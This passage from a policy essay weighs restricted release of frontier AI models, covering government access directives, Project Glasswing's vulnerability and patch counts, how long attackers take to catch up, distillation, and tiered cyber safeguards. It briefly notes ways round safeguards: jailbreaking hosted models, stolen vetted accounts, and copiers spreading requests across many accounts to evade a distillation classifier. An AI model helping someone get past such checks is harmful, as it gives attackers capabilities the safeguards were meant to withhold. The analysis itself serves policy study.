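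Accountability is also a good reason to have elected officials decide who may use a model. If it helps someone shut down a power grid, most of the harm will fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Some developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic wrote, while protesting the directive, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In April, OpenAI had rejected the idea of deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, although this is hard to reconcile with its own vetting of customers.

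Officials are accountable only if others can see what they decided and why. Congress questioned Kessler about the directive only after Commerce had lifted it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one without a law, a process or oversight. A threshold that depends on secret tests may need to stay classified, because publishing the tests could help developers train models to pass them. The government seems to have much less reason to hide how an organisation applies to become a partner or whom it can ask to reconsider a refusal.

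Secrecy also makes it difficult to rule out political favour. When Lutnick sent his letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts justify suspicion of a vendetta but don't prove one. Two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could have checked whether it treated the two companies alike.

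Hurel thinks the greater danger is capture, in which the government gradually shapes what companies offer by bargaining with each one separately. A company in a dispute with the government has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request, and one on good terms may not want to, since early cooperation could bring contracts and an advantage over rivals. She proposes a shared public standard for what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner. Companies would still face pressure, but they could point to the standard when officials asked for more. She admits that standards bodies work slowly, so she would start with minimum disclosure and a common vocabulary and leave formal standards for later.

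She also asks whether a security review needs the full 30 days of the preview, or whether 30 days was simply what officials and developers could agree on. The delays of 2026 were short compared with the developers' own. The directive kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks and OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days, whereas Anthropic had chosen to keep its Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks that spring. But customers can plan around a delay before launch, whereas in June Anthropic's customers lost a model on a Friday evening, without warning, after some had already built it into their products.

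Foreign customers have the least protection against a repeat. American users can complain to their representatives or sue, as Legion did, but an allied government or a European company has little influence over a Commerce Department letter. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring notice, reasons and an expiry date for any such order, while still letting officials act immediately in an emergency.

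## What restricted access gains and what it costs

The main argument for restricting access to a strong model, whether a company or a government chooses who may use it, is that defenders who get a capability first can repair weaknesses before attackers have it. For this to work, the model has to find flaws that attackers could not already find with other tools. Defenders then have to repair those flaws, and everyone who runs the software has to install the repairs, before attackers get a similar model. Project Glasswing is the fullest test so far, because Anthropic and outside researchers have both published counts of what the programme found and what happened next.

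### What Project Glasswing's members found

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the programme began, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6.

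Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities came from a survey. Only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that more than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity.

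Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Only 33 of the programme's roughly 190 members replied, about a sixth, and Anthropic seems to have simply scaled up their results to the full membership. The estimate would be too high if the members that found the most were the most likely to reply.

Some critics doubt that the model was special. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Mozilla's results also improved greatly, although its two figures come from different browser versions and perhaps different amounts of effort.

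But Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and says these models are worse at exploiting flaws. Attackers could therefore start on the easier flaws without waiting for a model like Mythos.

### How many of the flaws defenders fixed

The best public data on repairs come from open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

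Anthropic's explanations were that many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others were overwhelmed. A few maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest repairs if it covers only finished ones.

Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but outsiders therefore have to take much of the count of flaws on trust.

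Six months later, the recency of the reports no longer explained much of the delay in fixing flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws as it stood on 2 November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, and the ledger marked 217 as fixed. In the preceding eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

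Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 validated flaws that had been reported to maintainers and remained open, and adding the 217 repaired flaws gives 5,083 reports. Dividing the 217 repairs by all 37,966 findings gives a misleading rate of 0.6%, because most of those findings were still waiting to be checked or reported to maintainers.

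Even 4% may be too low. Garrity had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work, twice the number of repairs in the ledger, and maintainers often publish such entries together with a fix. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a newer count from Anthropic, with 629 repairs.

| Date of the count | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed | Source |
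|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 530 serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
| October | About 134,500 verified flaws from surveyed members and Anthropic's scans | More than 9,300 | At least 7% | Punto Informatico |
| 2 November | 5,083 open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 217 | 4% | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 30 November | 5,087 open-source flaws | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

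The two November counts cover almost the same number of flaws, so most of the gap between 4% and 12% probably comes from how or when Anthropic recorded repairs. Garrity notes that the company updates its ledger infrequently, in batches. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed members said how many flaws they had patched, so the October share is a minimum.

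Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla fixed every flaw it counted. Customers of Claude Security, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These organisations have paid staff and don't have to persuade a stranger that a flaw is real.

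The reports also take time to check. Testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanner for open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 were good enough for Anthropic to disclose, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was wrong.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. Of the 34 reports he had assessed or published by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine open. One project isn't enough to judge the scanner's accuracy, but Stenberg had to spend time on every wrong report.

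### What low exploitation proves

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other was in Rejetto, a file server. He concludes that the danger was exaggerated.

Supporters of Glasswing could read the same number as a success, because a flaw that defenders fix first is less useful to attackers. The number is not enough to tell which reading is right, because nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used without the programme, and the 442 exclude flaws that are still secret.

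Attackers exploit few vulnerabilities, whether or not AI found them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall, Todd reported. Attackers choose flaws that they can reach and profit from. A better measure of Glasswing would therefore be how many exposed, serious flaws its members fixed, but Anthropic's totals don't separate these from the rest.

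### How long attackers take to catch up

A head start ends most clearly when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about four months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

By AISI's range, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would have arrived between early August and early November. Anthropic expected more time. In June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

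The difference between the estimates matters, but neither gives a date when open-weight models will gain a particular ability. Each is an average over past models, and an open-weight model can match an older closed model on most tests while still failing at the hardest exploits. Attackers may also catch up by jailbreaking a hosted model, stealing a vetted account or, if they work for a rich state, training their own model.

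An attacker doesn't need a model as good as Mythos to find a particular flaw that Mythos found. Anthropic now expects different models to find the same bugs. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). The shorter deadline suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect its lead to keep others from finding these flaws for many months.

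The ledger partly supports this view. By November, Anthropic had marked more than a fifth of the public entries (1,654 of 7,349) as duplicates. Some may repeat Anthropic's own findings, so this share doesn't measure how often rivals rediscover flaws. But Garrity had warned in September that other people would find and fix flaws left waiting too long.

### How distillation shortens the lead

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers serve as worked examples that would otherwise take skilled people or a great deal of trial and error to produce.

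The answers are cheap compared with training a leading model. Suppose a rival wants 1 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. At GPT-6 Astra's price of 50 dollars per million tokens written, it would pay 100,000 dollars:

1,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 50 = 100,000

A single customer on OpenAI's highest standard tier can spend twice this amount in a month, so the published quotas would hardly slow the rival down. The rival would still have to pay for training, and a copy usually reproduces the original's abilities only partly.

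Tiered access protects some abilities better than others. A rival that questions Fable gets few answers about exploits because the classifiers block most such requests. But these models are general-purpose, so a rival that copies Fable's programming and reasoning might also get better at hacking without seeing any exploits.

Copying is hard for Fable's distillation classifier to detect because a copier's programming question can be identical to a customer's. The developer has to look for unusual volume or patterns, which a copier can hide by using many accounts. A stricter classifier is more likely to disrupt honest customers who run large batches of similar requests.

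Epoch's and AISI's estimates already reflect any copying that took place before they measured the lag, so shortening them again for distillation would count it twice. Better defences could lengthen the lead, but only over developers that depend on copying.

### Why the speed of repair matters as much as the lead

An invented example shows how repair and restriction work together. Defenders know of 10,000 flaws and have a lead of 120 days. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, 5,000 are left after 60 days and 2,500 when the lead ends. If halving the number takes 180 days, about 6,300 are left. In general:

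flaws left = 10,000 × (½)^(lead ÷ halving time)

| Length of the lead | Left if defenders halve the number every 60 days | Left if they halve it every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5,000 | 7,900 |
| 120 days | 2,500 | 6,300 |
| 240 days | 625 | 4,000 |
| 360 days | 156 | 2,500 |

Only the ratio of the lead to the repair time matters. Slow defenders would need a 360-day lead to do as well as fast defenders do with 120 days. A developer has little influence over its competitors' progress, but it can pay people to check reports and write patches, so spending on repair may achieve more than another month of secrecy.

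Halving the number of unfixed open-source flaws may take much longer than 180 days. By EconoTimes' count, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws. If those reports were 90 days old on average, and maintainers kept working at the same rate, halving the number would take about 470 days. After a 120-day lead, roughly 8,400 of 10,000 flaws would remain. The average age is a guess, so this estimate shows only how far the projects may be from the faster scenario.

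Disclosure deadlines also affect the result. With a halving time of 60 days, 71% of serious flaws would still be unfixed after 30 days, when Anthropic's new policy would make them public. Anthropic will agree on longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and in the documents that define internet protocols. For other software, it is assuming that a shorter deadline will make maintainers work faster and that rivals' models would soon find the flaws anyway. If it is wrong, it will reveal flaws to attackers who might have missed them.

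The formula treats all flaws alike, so it may make the defenders' position look worse than it is. Defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first. They can also remove code that outsiders don't need to reach, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Anthropic tried this second approach on 25 open-source projects, as TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reported. In version 10.6 of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, the maintainers blocked access to about 20% of the code for people who had not logged in. One such change may improve security more than many separate patches, but it can also break features people use.

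However, the formula doesn't cover what happens after a patch is released. A hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the patch, and attackers can compare the patch with the old code to find the flaw. Help Net Security reported that Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular advised businesses to prepare for more security notices than their update schedules could handle. Organisations in the programme can test a repair before it is public, but their customers learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

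### Which defenders and researchers restriction leaves out

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models "block most cyber work". Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with and without approved access on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attacks. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as without safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

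Because the tasks were attacks, the blocks were intentional and are not evidence of false alarms. They do show how much a user's tier affects what Claude will help with. If a town hired a freelance tester to attack its network, Claude would block much of the work, because individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access. A criminal using a slightly weaker downloadable model would not be blocked. The gap between tiers is smaller for people checking their own code, since the public models can still find and fix vulnerabilities.

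Restriction also favours organisations that many people depend on. Anthropic chose the members it added in June because an attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major breach at most of them could affect more than 100 million people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*. With few places available, this is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it leaves out organisations such as a rural clinic running old, specialised software, where an attack could seriously harm patients.

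Countries have a similar problem. The expanded programme included organisations in more than 15 countries, so most countries had none. A government whose country has no member has to wait for foreign companies to repair the software it uses, and cannot use the model to check its own tax system or power grid. Even ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was excluded in June.

Outside researchers often need more than permission to send prompts. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They found that too little access frequently limits research, and that the right kind varies greatly between fields. Studying how a model represents a dangerous idea requires seeing its internal calculations. Testing whether safety training survives further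 training requires permission and tools to retrain the model. Measuring how answers change over time mainly requires the developer to keep an old version available.

Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that would provide such access without handing over the weights. These APIs would suit the first and third of these researchers better than an ordinary customer account, and a developer could run the second one's training jobs on its own machines. Providing this access would take staff time and create new ways to steal information. But without outside research, the public has to rely on the developer's account of the danger and the safeguards. Garrity had to assess Glasswing from public records, and the developer had decided what many of them contained.

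### Companies that choose who may compete

A developer that vets security companies also influences which of them can offer the best service. If one company can use Mythos to look for flaws and a rival cannot, customers have a good reason to choose the first. The partners that OpenAI allows to build its cyber models into products have an advantage over a start-up still waiting for approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so some applicants are their competitors. The companies may decide every case fairly, but if one of them refused a competitor, neither that business nor other outsiders could tell whether the refusal was meant to protect the public or the company's own products.

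The developer keeps the greatest advantage, since its staff can use models that no customer may buy. If restriction lasts for years and the models keep improving, a few companies and the officials who influence them could decide which businesses, scientists and governments get the most useful tools. Stix and colleagues raised this concern about models that stay inside a company, and giving access to a very small group of approved customers would reduce it only a little.

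### What developers offer in reply

Anthropic has widened its programme considerably since the spring. Todd reports that critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, can apply for Defense Access. Small security firms, open-source maintainers and individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can also apply. This answers much of the complaint about small organisations, if they have someone with the time to apply and to use the model well.

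Free help for open-source developers reduces the downside of restricted access. Eligible contributors can get six free months of Claude Ultra, a paid plan. OSS Scanner runs Anthropic's strongest models over a project's code and sends the findings to its maintainers. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on some of the internet's most important encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

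OSS Scanner sends its findings without human review, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with serious reports. The projects with the fewest volunteers may be the least able to benefit. In June, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them. The scanner speeds up disclosure by leaving maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where possible, but a maintainer still has to check that it works and does not introduce another flaw.

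Finished products such as Claude Security avoid the need for vetting, and, judging by the 2,100 repairs in three weeks, they also seem to suit the organisations best placed to fix their own code. For researchers, Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program and has supported two public benchmarks of models' ability to write exploits. Benchmarks let outsiders compare models but not inspect them, so they provide only part of what Bucknall and Trager asked for.

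### Four positions on release

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about who should have a strong model. They differ mainly in how much good they expect from more defenders and how much harm they expect from a single attacker. Those expectations should depend on the field.

A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Once a maintainer repairs a software flaw, everyone who installs the new version is protected. Protecting people from a new virus takes longer. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer to get them. Biologists can use a head start to develop vaccines, tests and better screening of DNA orders, but they cannot fix a list of known weaknesses within months.

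| Position | What must be true in cybersecurity | What must be true in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access with verification | Additional defenders repair more than the attackers who slip through can exploit | Safeguards can allow ordinary research while blocking the few most dangerous steps |
| Narrow access first | Members repair the most important flaws, and users install the repairs, before the lead ends | A small group can produce protection for everyone during the lead, or developers keep access narrow for much longer |
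| Open weights | Defenders gain more from unrestricted copies than attackers do | The model adds little to what a dangerous person could already do |
| No release above some level | Vetting and monitoring cannot control the risk, and other developers also hold back | One misuse could be catastrophic, and other developers also hold back |

Broad access with verification, which OpenAI championed in April, has a strong case in cybersecurity because repair is the bottleneck. Thousands of organisations can fix their own code at the same time, and each knows its systems better than an outsider. The case depends on good vetting and on new users repairing the flaws they find. Admitting thousands of people almost guarantees that attackers will get hold of some accounts. And if new users mostly send reports to the same overworked volunteers, more access could lengthen the volunteers' backlog.

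In biology, the case for broad access is weaker for the most dangerous abilities than for everything else. Many scientists need help with gene therapy or drug development, but few need a model that can design a more dangerous virus. Broad access is reasonable if a developer can separate these kinds of work. The wide block on Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic could not yet do this well in June.

Anthropic's narrow start made sense for software that billions of people use, because makers such as Mozilla could repair flaws before outsiders knew of them. The results for volunteer projects are much less convincing, since most of the reported flaws were still open after half a year. A longer exclusive period would help these projects only if they also got more people to make repairs. If the lead is only four to seven months, a developer has limited time to widen the programme before the excluded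 defenders face attackers with comparable tools.

In biology, by contrast, a few months are not enough to make the world safe from a new pathogen, so narrow access is most useful as a lasting barrier. That barrier works only as long as nobody publishes a comparable model, so how far open-weight models lag behind matters even more than in cybersecurity.

Supporters of open weights can point to the drawbacks of restriction. A clinic can run a downloaded model on its own machines without applying to anyone, and a letter like the one Lutnick sent in June could not switch it off. Researchers can inspect and retrain it, and no company can keep a competitor from using it. In cybersecurity, these benefits are considerable for models well behind the frontier, because defenders have already had time to use stronger ones. But releasing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended systems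 gives it to attackers on the first day, while many defenders need months to install patches.

Publishing the weights is much riskier in biology, because there is no quick fix if a model helps someone make a pathogen. A developer would need good evidence beforehand that the model adds little to what people can already do, even after someone has retrained it to stop refusing. In its new conditions for publishing weights, DeepSeek acknowledges that some models might fail such a test.

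Withholding a model from everyone is the right choice if no customer can be trusted with it, or if the model might act against its users' wishes. Toh and Jain take this view of systems beyond their Capability Boundary. Below that boundary, withholding a model can weaken cybersecurity, because if another developer releases a similar one six months later, defenders will face the attacks without having used the time to prepare. Defenders in biology would lose less, because they can fix fewer weaknesses during a short head start, and avoiding even one catastrophe could justify giving up many useful discoveries.

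A developer that withholds a model from customers may still use it internally, so a ban on release would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Anyone who thinks a system is too dangerous for vetted customers therefore has to explain why its developer should be allowed to build and run it.
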